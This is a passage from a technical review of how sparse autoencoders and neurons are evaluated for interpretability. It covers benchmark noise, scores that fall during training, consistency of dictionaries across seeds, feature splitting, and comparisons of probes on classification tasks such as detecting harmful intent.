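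Autointerp scores from different papers are hard to compare, even though repeated runs of one pipeline with different seeds agree closely. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variance in these scores to choices in the pipeline, and larger models also raise the scores by writing better descriptions.

### Scores that fall during training

Chanin next followed four SAEs, two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka, through 1.5 billion tokens of training on Gemma-2-2B. Reconstruction, both kinds of sparse probing, autointerp and the combined RAVEL score improved in all four. TPP improved for N up to 10, but both TPP and SCR fell in all four SAEs for N of 50 or more. SCR also fell in both BatchTopK SAEs at the default N = 10.

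In those two SAEs, SCR fell by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens. Over the 1.4 billion tokens covered by Chanin's fit, the total drops are about 0.09 and 0.05, both above the smallest reliable difference of 0.031.

A researcher who trusted such a score would prefer a half-trained SAE to a finished one, and might reject a change that made training more effective. Chanin concludes that the scores make an untrained SAE look better than a trained one. The analysis doesn't quite support this, because it left out the untrained starting point and fitted the trends only after the first 100 million tokens. The falling scores could also reflect a real decline in quality. For example, absorption might grow during training and make concepts harder to remove. Synthetic data help because researchers can compare the scores with true quality.

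### Comparing scores with known features

For this test, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench, using five designs at seven sparsity levels. He rebuilt three of the evaluations with known features in place of concepts such as professions. Autointerp requires real text and RAVEL requires a language model, so neither could be tested this way. The table shows Spearman correlations, which compare two rankings and run from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. As before, MCC scores the latents' directions, and F1 scores when they fire. The sparse probing rows are for single features that are common enough for the SAEs to learn.

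| Score | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Sparse probing, k = 4 | 0.76 | 0.46 |
| Sparse probing, k = 16 | 0.49 | −0.22 |
| TPP, N = 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP, N = 500 | 0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| SCR, N = 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

Chanin accepts a score if it tracks either measure, and sparse probing tracks MCC reasonably well. However, probing accuracy saturates early, so it stops distinguishing between good SAEs. At k = 16, accuracy was above 0.99 for almost every SAE, while their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

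No tested value of N makes TPP pass both this test and the training test. At N = 10, TPP improves during training but has no relation to MCC. Its correlation at that N was higher with MCC on rare features that the SAEs were not expected to learn (0.42) than with MCC on common ones (−0.03). At N = 500, TPP tracks MCC but falls during training.

SCR looks better at N = 10, but 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher on it than an oracle, a perfect SAE that Chanin built with the true directions and activations. This may be because the oracle represents the unwanted feature with only one or two latents, so most of the ten deletions remove other latents, some of which the classifier needs. This would also explain why better SAEs score worse when N is large, but Chanin did not test it.

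On three altered versions of the synthetic data, SCR's correlation with MCC ranged from −0.10 to 0.90. This is weaker evidence than the wide range suggests, because each version had only five trained SAEs, and the correlation between two unrelated rankings of five items has a standard deviation of 0.5.

Sparsity may also drive some of the correlations in the table. F1 mostly fell as L0 rose, while MCC rose slightly or stayed level. A score that depended only on L0 could therefore correlate with either measure. Karvonen and colleagues found that many SAEBench scores depend strongly on L0. They recommend training each design at several L0 values between 20 and 200 and comparing designs across that range.

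### Deliberately broken SAEs

Chanin also made two broken copies of a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents. In the first, the latents fire as before, but their decoder directions are shuffled, so each latent adds back another latent's direction. The second has random weights and the same L0 as the original.

| Score | Original | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, k = 5 | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
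| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Autointerp | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, N = 10 | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| RAVEL, combined | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

Both kinds of sparse probing and autointerp use only the latents' activations, so they cannot detect a shuffled decoder. Good scores on them therefore do not support comparing decoder directions with mean differences or token directions. Even MCC and F1 would miss a shuffled decoder, because MCC matches decoder directions to true ones regardless of which latent each belongs to, and F1 measures only firing. Of the scores that respond to the decoder, only RAVEL's combined score also passed the reseeding and training tests.

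Even an SAE with random weights, which has learned nothing, can reach a probing accuracy of 0.74, and a score of 0.694 on autointerp is no better than always answering "no". *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) reports a similar problem with CKNNA, a metric for vision models on which an untrained SAE scored higher than trained ones.

The random networks discussed earlier are a harder test for autointerp. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), a later version of the paper by Heap and colleagues, reports autointerp scores for random networks that are surprisingly close to those for trained models. Karvonen and colleagues also found that the trained version of Pythia-1B scored only slightly higher than the random one on autointerp, but much higher on sparse probing and SCR. TPP was higher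 for the random model, but they caution against reading much into this because probes on that model start from a lower accuracy.

### Agreement between scores

If the scores all measured one underlying quality, they should rank SAEs in a similar order. The average Spearman correlation between scores was 0.44 for the four SAEs in the training test, which differed greatly, but only 0.08 for four Matryoshka SAEs that differed in a single training setting. Even within sparse probing, the rankings at k = 1 and k = 10 had a correlation of −0.4.

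Both averages are rough because each ranking covers only four SAEs. The higher one also counts several versions of the same score, such as SCR at different values of N. Scores can also disagree without being defective, because noise reduces any correlation and improving one property can worsen another. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reanalyzed SAEBench and found a correlation of −0.66 between completeness (how fully an SAE captures the activations) and monosemanticity (how interpretable each latent is). The correlation was −0.88 among SAEs with about 4,000 latents. For vision SAEs, *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found mostly weak or moderate correlations between metrics.

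Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) still used SCR and TPP as supporting evidence in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, which compares language models trained on their own output with models trained on real text. In Gemma-2-2B, the TPP difference changed sign between layers and generations with no clear pattern, which noise alone could produce.

### How many runs a difference needs

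Suppose one SAE scores 0.742 and another 0.722 on sparse probing with k = 1, and the standard deviation across seeds is 0.009. With one run each, the smallest reliable difference is 3.93 × 0.009 = 0.035, so the 0.02 gap could easily be noise. The gap would be too small even if the standard deviation were known exactly, since the threshold would then be 1.96 × √2 × 0.009 = 0.025.

Averaging S runs of each SAE lowers the threshold to

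t × s × √(2/S)

where t comes from the t-distribution with 2S − 2 degrees of freedom. Three runs each give 2.78 × 0.009 × √(2/3) = 0.0204, so a gap of 0.02 still just misses. Five runs each give 2.31 × 0.009 × √(2/5) = 0.013, and the gap is reliable. Chanin quotes lower thresholds of roughly 1.6s for three runs and 1.0s for five, but the formula gives 2.27s and 1.46s.

These runs show only that one particular SAE scores higher than another. They don't show that its design is better, because training the same design again gives a different SAE. Chanin trained each of the four Matryoshka variants from three random starts. For sparse probing at k = 1, the choice of variant accounted for 5% of the variance and the random start for 71%. The variant accounted for more than 20% of the variance in only 7 of 34 scores, including reconstruction error, sae-probes at k = 1 and k = 5, and RAVEL's combined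 score. The variants may be about equally good on the other properties, but a single training run of each could not show which was best.

To compare two existing SAEs, a researcher should use sae-probes at k = 1 or k = 5, add RAVEL's combined score if the decoder directions matter, and leave out SCR and TPP. One benchmark run per SAE is enough if the gap exceeds the threshold for that score. Ideally, the researcher should recalculate the threshold for the SAEs being compared, since noise varied by up to a factor of two between SAEs. To compare two SAE designs, the researcher should train each from at least three random starts, preferably five, at similar L0, and use the spread between those training runs as s. The researcher should also choose the score beforehand, because two equally good SAEs compared on 34 scores would appear to differ reliably on one or two by chance.

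## Whether dictionaries agree with one another and with neurons

If two SAEs are trained on the same activations with the same settings but different random starting weights, any difference between their dictionaries comes from SAE training rather than from the language model. If a probe direction matches a latent in only one of the dictionaries, the mismatch is therefore weak evidence about the model. Dictionaries of different sizes raise the same problem, because no size is obviously correct. A model's neurons don't vary in this way, because they require no training beyond the model's own. Several studies from late 2026 also argue that neurons are easier to interpret than most researchers had assumed.

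### Overlap across random seeds

In the best-known measurement, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) paired the latents of two SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm and counted pairs with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 as matches. For SAEs with 131,072 latents on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of latents had a match in an SAE trained with another seed. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs did, which fits the earlier finding that this penalty prevents tiles. But tiles were only about 1% of working latents, so something else must explain most of the unmatched 70%.

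An unmatched latent can still be correct. Suppose a model had 437,000 equally useful features and each SAE found a random 131,072 of them. Two SAEs would then share about 30% of their latents, even though every latent in both was correct. Alternatively, the two SAEs might divide the same content differently, or the unmatched latents might mostly fit noise. Pooling latents from several runs would give a researcher a fuller list of features in the first case, but only more arbitrary directions in the other two.

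Song and colleagues argue in their position paper that researchers should make consistency between runs a goal in its own right, since nobody can replicate a finding about a latent that appears in only one run. They measure consistency by pairwise MCC, and report that TopK SAEs on language-model activations can reach 0.80 with suitable settings. This figure is not directly comparable with the 30% above, because MCC is an average cosine and the 30% is a share above a threshold. If every pair has a cosine of 0.80, the MCC is 0.80 and all the latents count as shared. The MCC is also 0.80 if 60% of the pairs are identical and the rest have a cosine of 0.5, but then only 60% count.

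Consistency is worth pursuing if consistent dictionaries also tend to be correct. Choi and colleagues found that they do on synthetic data, where agreement between seeds had a correlation of 0.90 with recovery of the true directions across methods and settings. For the latents' activations, the correlation was 0.99. However, the settings ranged from easy to very hard, and a hard setting lowers both agreement and recovery, which would produce a high correlation by itself. A correlation pooled over many settings therefore doesn't show whether the more consistent of two SAE designs is more accurate on the same data, which is what someone choosing between them for one real model needs to know.

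Some methods are also consistent for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Principal component analysis gives the same directions every time it runs on the same data, whether or not those directions are features. Absorption could be just as repeatable, because the merged dictionary has the lower loss and training favors lower loss whatever the seed. Disagreement between seeds is therefore more informative than agreement, since it shows that at least one of the dictionaries is incomplete or wrong.

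### Larger dictionaries and feature splitting

When researchers increase the number of latents, several specific latents often replace a general one. They call this feature splitting. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton and colleagues found a broad San Francisco latent in a smaller SAE. In their largest SAE, the latents near the one for the Golden Gate Bridge included some for particular places in the city, such as Alcatraz and the Presidio. If this continued indefinitely, the list of concepts in a model would depend on how many latents the researcher chose.

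*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tests whether SAEs converge on a canonical set of units, meaning a unique and complete list of features that cannot be broken down further. Its first technique, SAE stitching, moves latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some of these latents improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction, so they carried information it had missed. Others could only replace latents the smaller SAE already had. A larger SAE therefore adds information and also divides the information in the smaller SAE into different latents.

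Their second technique, the meta-SAE, is an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE instead of on activations. Many latents turned out to combine more general ones. For example, a latent for Einstein broke down into parts for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Leask and colleagues conclude that latents of larger SAEs are not atomic, and suggest researchers either look for canonical units by other means or choose the SAE size that suits their task.

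The stitching result shows that small SAEs are incomplete, but it is compatible with a fixed list of features that larger SAEs cover more fully. The meta-SAE result is harder to reconcile with a fixed list, but it shows only that the decoder directions share components. The model might build Einstein out of parts, or it might store Einstein as a separate feature whose direction overlaps with that of "scientist" because the two occur together. Decomposing the decoder directions can't distinguish between these possibilities.

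### A theory of atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) make the case for a fixed list of features in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that every representation is a sum of at most K directions from a fixed dictionary of M atoms, and that the directions are distinct enough for the representation to determine which atoms are present. They prove that the dictionary is essentially unique if the inputs also cover every combination of K atoms richly enough. Any smaller dictionary that still describes every input exactly must use at least twice as many directions for at least one input.

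They illustrate this with someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". The new word saves space until the person has to describe a tree on its own, which now takes "sidewalktree" and a second word meaning "without the sidewalk". Using the separate words "tree" and "sidewalk" is better.

Real SAEs have far fewer latents than M and reconstruct their inputs imperfectly, so Peng and colleagues prove a second result, the recovery principle, for that case. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which atom i is active, and number the atoms from most to least common. For a dictionary of m directions, define the tail as

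T(m) = p_{m+1} + p_{m+2} + … + p_M

The tail T(m) is the average number of active atoms per input that rank too low to fit in the dictionary. Atom i is guaranteed a match if pᵢ ≥ C · T(m), where C is a constant that doesn't depend on m or M. Enlarging the dictionary shrinks the tail, so the guarantee extends to rarer atoms while still covering the common ones. The guarantee requires a dictionary with nearly the lowest possible error, the correct K, and no pair of atoms in which one almost always accompanies the other.

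The guarantee is weak in absolute terms. If prevalence follows a power law, with pᵢ proportional to i^(−α) and α above 1, the number of guaranteed atoms grows as m^(1 − 1/α), where m is the number of latents, so the guaranteed share of the dictionary falls as m grows. For α = 2, the number grows as the square root of m, and a 32-fold increase from 4,096 to 131,072 latents yields only 5.7 times as many guaranteed atoms. Peng and colleagues acknowledge this, but their simulated SAEs recovered many more atoms than the theorem guarantees.

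Parent-child pairs violate the condition on pairs, since a child atom never appears without its parent. A separate theorem covers this case, but it guarantees only that each atom has some latent that fires when the atom is present, and nothing about that latent's direction. Suppose the parent's direction p and the child's direction c are perpendicular unit vectors. An SAE can use p and c − p instead, with the parent latent firing more strongly whenever the child is present. Both latents still fire on exactly the right inputs, but c − p has a cosine of only 0.71 with c. A researcher who finds a poor geometric match for a specific concept should therefore check when the latents fire before concluding that the dictionary lacks the concept.

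### Testing the theory

The theory predicts that many latents in a small SAE will reappear in every larger one, that SAEs trained on different data will share the features common in both datasets, and that a large enough SAE will have latents for both parent and child features. Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn a whole text into a single vector. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 90 million texts, and raised the number of active latents from 32 in the smallest SAEs to 128 in the two largest.

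For the first prediction, they took an SAE with 4,096 latents and looked for one-to-one matches, with a cosine of at least 0.7, in each of five larger SAEs. About 73% of the Gemini directions and 69% of the Nemotron directions had a match in all five. When they matched latents by activation correlation instead, again with a threshold of 0.7, the shares were 60% and 66%. Common latents were more likely to persist, as the theory predicts. Larger SAEs kept about as many broad latents as smaller ones and added a long tail of narrow ones. By contrast, clusters from k-means, an algorithm that sorts inputs into a chosen number of groups, got smaller as their number increased.

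For the second, they trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five collections of text, including one built from Wikipedia and one without it. Depending on the pair of collections, 26% to 59% of SAE directions matched. At most 15% of principal components matched, with a median of 1%. This is a weak baseline, because components with similar variance can rotate freely when the data change slightly. The SAE figures are still far above chance, since the best match among 16,384 random directions in 3,072 dimensions would have a cosine of only about 0.08.

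The third prediction concerns feature splitting. Peng and colleagues used labelled hierarchies of word prefixes, places and biological species, and found the latent whose firing best matched each label. Average F1 was highest with 65,536 or 131,072 latents at every level of all three hierarchies. For some parent labels, F1 fell and then recovered as the number of latents grew. The table shows how the latent for words beginning with "a" behaves in the Gemini SAEs, giving the share of words with each longer prefix that activate it.

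| Latents | Active per input | "ab" | "ah" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 96% | 100% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 24% | 100% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 95% | 100% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle row, separate latents represent "ab", "ap" and "as", and each of their directions mixes the specific prefix with the general "a" direction. Peng and colleagues call such mixtures molecules. With very few latents, one molecule represents the whole family. With a few more, each parent–child pair has its own molecule, and the parent latent stops firing on most of the family. With enough latents, the parent and child directions separate.

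The dip may be due to the number of active latents, which rose along with dictionary size. It disappeared when Peng and colleagues gave the smaller SAEs as many active latents as the largest ones. The theory is also compatible with the earlier arithmetic on absorption, because that arithmetic relied on a sparsity penalty, while the theory sets only an upper limit on active latents. An SAE below that limit gains nothing by merging a parent with its child.

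### Where the two accounts conflict

Small SAEs are incomplete on both accounts, but the accounts differ on what decomposing latents shows. Leask and colleagues decomposed the latents of larger SAEs into more general components and concluded that no SAE size gives basic units. Peng and colleagues decomposed the latents of smaller SAEs into those of their largest one and concluded that the smaller SAEs contained molecules. For instance, one latent in a 4,096-latent SAE fired both on mathematical transforms and on questions about the Transformers film franchise. In the largest SAE, separate latents covered the word "transform", the franchise, electrical transformers and the general idea of change.

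The second analysis is partly circular, because it defines the latents of the largest SAE as atoms. An SAE with a million latents might split them further. Some independent evidence suggests that they are less mixed than the latents of smaller SAEs. Among 22 latents for prefixes beginning with "a", the median cosine between pairs fell from 0.144 in the SAE with 32,768 latents to 0.008 in the SAE with 131,072, about the value expected for unrelated directions. But the number of active latents also doubled between those two SAEs, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size either.

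On the atomic account, the Einstein latent would be a composite that forms when an SAE is allowed too few active latents per input. Peng and colleagues explain the San Francisco cluster the same way, and suggest that the sparsity penalty on Anthropic's SAEs was too high. A direct test would train several SAEs of the same size on a language model's residual stream, allow each one more active latents than the last, and apply a meta-SAE to each. If the account is right, the shared components should diminish as more latents are allowed. If they remain at every sparsity level, the argument against canonical units becomes much stronger.

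The activations also differ. Leask and colleagues studied SAEs for language models, which normally process one activation per token. An embedding instead summarises a whole text and comes from a model trained to place similar texts close together. That training might favour a stable set of topics. Peng and colleagues say that residual streams should be tested next.

A cosine threshold of 0.7 can also hide the splitting that the two sides disagree about. The 2,048-latent SAE's direction for "a" has a cosine of roughly 0.9 with the corresponding direction in the largest SAE, so the two count as a match. But the smaller SAE's latent fires on 24% of "ab" words, while its counterpart fires on 95%. The high persistence of directions therefore doesn't imply that matched latents fire on the same words. Agreement between the two embedding models also depends on the threshold. Their largest SAEs had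 about 11,000 latents (8% of the dictionary) with matching activations at a correlation threshold of 0.7, and 27,000 at 0.5.

The apparent conflict with Paulo and Belrose arises partly because the percentages refer to dictionaries of different sizes. Roughly 70% persistence in an SAE with 4,096 latents is about 3,000 latents, or 2% of a dictionary with 131,072. The larger dictionary could contain that many stable latents even if most of its latents changed between seeds. Since common features persist more often, a researcher can expect to find a common concept in most dictionaries, but would need to check several seeds before concluding that a rare one is absent.

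### The return to neurons

Using neurons requires no choice of seed or dictionary size. Neurons also keep their identity after finetuning, so *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compares each neuron in a finetuned model with the same neuron in the base model. The usual objection to neurons is that they are polysemantic. In 2023, an OpenAI project counted only about 1.7% of them as interpretable by its most generous measure.

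In the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Goodfire, October 2026), Cammarata argues that researchers misread the evidence for superposition. The early examples came largely from InceptionV1, an image model whose last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata retrained it with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Across a 300-fold range of sizes, smaller versions had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, but these did not combine unrelated things. Similarly, larger SAE dictionaries divide the general latents found in smaller ones.

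Neurons in current language models can take large negative values as well as positive ones, and the two signs of a neuron's activation, called its poles, add opposite vectors to the residual stream. The essay estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Many apparently unrelated jobs turn out to be extensions of an original one. One neuron began by detecting "iy", grew to detect "diy", and then came to detect "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

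The number of concepts a neuron represents depends on what counts as one concept and on how weak an activation the researcher includes. A neuron for Donald Trump also responds, more weakly, to related people and MAGA hats. Cammarata acknowledges this, calls the essay a working hypothesis, and advises against relying heavily on a single score. The 90% figure is therefore better evidence that neurons rarely combine unrelated concepts than that each neuron represents exactly one.

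In Goodfire's more systematic companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many MLP blocks, called experts. They first set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero on every forward pass, which raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence on later layers came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd.

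Next, they traced which earlier neurons drove each firing and which later neurons it affected, then grouped firings with similar circuits into modes. Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. This method can group different-looking texts into one mode if the neuron performs the same computation on them, so a neuron with a single mode can still have top examples on different topics.

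AI agents wrote a description of each neuron from their own experiments. A judge model used the descriptions to predict whether the neuron would fire on a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random text. When the researchers removed a neuron, replacing its strong activations with values simulated from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage. Agents could also write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of ten billion tokens.

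The 95% figure comes from the least demanding of these tests, since random text is rarely related to a given neuron and even a vague description would rule most of it out. The simulation is a harder test because it requires predicting how strongly the neuron fires on each token. Neither figure alone shows that neurons are better units than other directions in the same space. A random mixture of neurons might look just as interpretable, so Tigges and colleagues include random-direction baselines in their circuit analysis. If neurons are the natural units, a random mixture should need many more modes than a single neuron.

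### Judging neurons by what they write

Shone and Dunlap (2026) study a neuron's output instead of its input in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, work done for the Anthropic Fellows Program. Each neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. They interpret this vector with the Jacobian lens, which gives it a score for each token in the vocabulary. They check their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving the neurons' outputs to other layers.

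One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires both on a prompt about a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel (John). The neuron adds "John" in both cases, but a researcher who looked only at the inputs would call it polysemantic. The name is also missing from an automatic description of when the neuron fires. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, so researchers can compare neurons from different layers more easily than many had assumed.

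The 1% figure is for sampled cases and Cammarata's 90% is for poles, so the two can't be compared directly. The 1% figure also doesn't contradict the older finding that neurons fire on unrelated inputs, as the "John" neuron still does. Someone using that neuron to detect religious text would get false positives from cybersecurity text. Its effect on the output is still clear, so a neuron can be a poor detector but useful for intervention.

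The result also depends on the lens. The scores might miss a second concept that has no single-token name, in which case the true rate of mixed outputs would be higher. Anthropic also reports that the lens averages over some token positions with very noisy gradients, which corrupt the result. A later version reduces this problem by fitting different groups of activations separately.

### Objections to the neuron results

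inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tested whether Goodfire's sparsity result holds in other models. It covers 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, and asks how many neurons each must keep on a token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In all four families of dense models, meaning those without separate experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number.

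| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% while the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the count still rose. The falling share supports the claim that each neuron is selective, but the rising count matters to anyone who wants to explain a whole prediction, since a list of 286,000 clear neurons is still too long to read. For most predictions, far fewer neurons probably matter to any particular question, but the sparsity test alone doesn't identify them.

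inneratom-ai also questions the 7.8% of neurons that Goodfire's test kept. The test left one expert that processes every token untouched, and counting that expert raises the share to about 18%. Ranking all the neurons together lowers it again to 12% for the same loss. A further concern is that the router may do some of the work attributed to neurons. An expert's neurons seem selective partly because they receive only certain tokens. In two mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked almost as selective when a clustering algorithm sorted the tokens instead of the router. inneratom-ai did not run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

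Another objection, from testingthewaters (2026) in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, is that explanations matter most for safety when a model does something unexpected, so their accuracy on ordinary text may be a poor guide. The post suggests testing neurons on nonsense, system prompts, tokens that trigger strange behaviour, patterns that the model must learn from the prompt, and attempts to bypass its safeguards. A neuron could play a different role on these inputs than on ordinary text. The same objection applies to SAE latents, whose descriptions also usually come from a sample of ordinary text.

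Older evidence from vision points the other way. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that neurons gave less complete and less interpretable explanations than principal components in AlexNet, an early image classifier. On Cammarata's account, the cause would be AlexNet's old architecture, much as with InceptionV1. That is plausible, but the retrained InceptionV1 is a single case, and language models differ from image classifiers in many other ways.

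### Comparing neurons with latents

Neurons and SAE latents can both be interpretable without matching one another. A residual-stream SAE describes the sum of what all earlier layers have written, and a neuron contributes only one term to that sum. Suppose 20 neurons each write a unit vector that has a cosine of 0.5 with a direction v, and the parts of these vectors perpendicular to v are also perpendicular to one another. No neuron would match v at a threshold of 0.7. But if all 20 fire equally, their components along v add in the same direction while the other parts point in different directions, so the sum has a cosine of 0.93 with v, and an SAE could learn v as one latent.

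Factual recall seems to depend on groups of neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, which generally represented concepts related to the fact. A researcher who finds no single neuron for a latent should therefore test whether a small group of neurons writes the latent's direction together. If so, the two bases describe the same computation at different levels of detail, and the researcher can use the neurons to see how the model produces what the latent detects.

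## Comparing how well each basis detects a concept

Labelled examples allow a more practical comparison than geometry does. A researcher picks a concept, such as harmful requests, builds one classifier from each basis, and scores the classifiers on new texts. In most published comparisons, an ordinary linear probe on the full activation matches or outperforms classifiers built from SAE latents. How much this counts against SAEs depends on how fair the comparison was and why the probe did better.

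### Making the comparison fair

Every method should use the same activations, the same split into training, validation and test examples, and the same amount of tuning. A probe on the full activation has thousands of weights and overfits without a penalty on large weights (regularisation). The best penalty differs between tasks and methods, so the researcher should fit each probe with several penalties, keep the version with the best validation score, and use the test set only for the final score.

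Choosing latents is part of the fitting, so it should be done without the test set. With 50 positive and 50 negative test examples, the AUROC of a random score averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.06. The best of 131,072 independent random scores would reach roughly 0.75. Real latents are correlated and mostly inactive, so chance would raise the best AUROC less, but choosing the best latent on the test set would still inflate its score.

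The researcher should also state the k of every k-sparse probe. Comparing 16 latents with 16 neurons shows which basis concentrates the concept in fewer coordinates, while comparing them with a full probe shows whether 16 latents are enough. Some test data should differ from the training data in a known way, such as by being in another language. A classifier that relies on a cue that merely accompanied the concept in training will do well on similar data but badly on shifted data. Any difference between methods also has to exceed the noise in probing scores discussed earlier.

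### Why a full probe should beat a single latent

Before its threshold, a latent computes uᵢ · h + bᵢ, which has the same form as a linear probe. Training a full probe searches over every direction, including uᵢ, so with enough data the probe should do at least as well as any one latent. The threshold seldom helps the latent, because it only turns low values into ties. Training also uses the labels, and the probe can cancel interference, as in the earlier "cat" example.

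A latent can score lower than a probe even if it perfectly detects something the network represents. Suppose half of the harmful prompts in a test set concern weapons and half concern fraud, and a latent fires on every weapons prompt and nothing else. Each weapons prompt ranks above every harmless prompt, while each fraud prompt ties with all of them, so the AUROC is (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75. A probe that combines the two topics could reach 1. The latent scores lower because the label covers more than the latent detects, so the score doesn't show whether the latent corresponds to a real feature.

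This argument applies only to single latents. If a concept is present whenever an activation extends far along u in either direction, two latents with encoder directions u and −u can detect it together, but no linear probe can. SAE probes with several latents could therefore outperform linear probes in principle.

### The 113-dataset study

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked for conditions in which SAE probes outperform other probes. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, including grammaticality, logical entailment, the sport an athlete plays and whether a headline made the front page. Their main experiments used activations from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B at the last token of each text, with SAEs from Gemma Scope.

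The SAE probes were k-sparse logistic regressions with k = 16 and k = 128, on SAEs with about 16,000, 131,000 and one million latents. The baselines were logistic regression on the full activation and four other standard classifiers, each with ten hyperparameter settings.

The "quiver of arrows" test measures whether a researcher who already has the baselines would gain from adding SAE probes. For each task, the researcher picks the method with the best validation AUROC and records its test AUROC, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. Adding SAE probes can lower the test AUROC. Suppose the best baseline scores 0.91 on both validation and test data, while an SAE probe scores 0.92 on validation and 0.90 on test. The researcher switches to the SAE probe, and the test AUROC falls by 0.01.

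With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, the procedure chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected this, because a full probe should already do well when data are plentiful. They hoped interpretable latents would help more in four harder regimes.

| Regime | What they varied | Average result |
|---|---|---|
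| Little data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No gain from adding SAE probes |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | No gain from adding SAE probes |
| Label noise | 0% to 50% of training labels flipped | SAE probe below logistic regression |
| Shifted data | Test texts altered or translated, on 8 tasks | SAE probe below logistic regression |

In the last two regimes, the validation data don't resemble the test data, so Kantamneni and colleagues compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression instead of choosing a method by its validation score. They repeated every test except the one on shifted data on Llama-3.1-8B and again found no overall advantage for SAE probes. On Gemma-2-2B, newer SAE designs scored slightly higher than older ones, but the trend was not statistically significant.

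An earlier Anthropic study found a slight advantage for SAE probes on one biology dataset. It took each latent's maximum over all tokens in the text, whereas the main experiments by Kantamneni and colleagues used only the last token. When they tried the maximum on 60 of their tasks, the share of tasks on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the baseline still used only the last token. When they added a baseline that learns which tokens to attend to, the share fell to 8.7%, so more than half of the apparent wins had come from giving the SAE probe more text.

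### How a good latent fails on new data

One of the shifted tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". A single latent described as "mentions of living rooms" had an AUROC of 0.99 on English test sentences but 0.64 after they were translated into French. Kantamneni and colleagues tested the latent on translations of the phrase into 15 languages. It was most active on the English phrase and did not fire on the French one.

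The latent detects the English phrase almost perfectly, but its description doesn't mention that it is limited to English. A researcher who saw only the English results would probably call it a latent for living rooms in general. The full probe was also trained on English examples, but it transferred better to French, presumably because its direction captured some of what the English and French activations have in common.

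### Google DeepMind's test on harmful intent

Also in 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published negative results on detecting prompts in which the user wants help with something harmful, a task closer to practical safety work. They expected sparse SAE probes to transfer better than full probes, because a probe restricted to a few clean concepts would be less able to learn accidental patterns in its training data.

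The training data combined harmful requests from HarmBench with harmless ones from Alpaca, two public datasets. Some of the harmful prompts included jailbreaks, which are texts meant to get a model to comply with a harmful request. Other prompts contained harmful-looking text inside an innocent task, such as counting its words. The shifted test set used different source datasets, jailbreaks and innocent tasks. There were 4,046 training, 1,014 validation and 3,850 shifted test examples. The activations came from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B.

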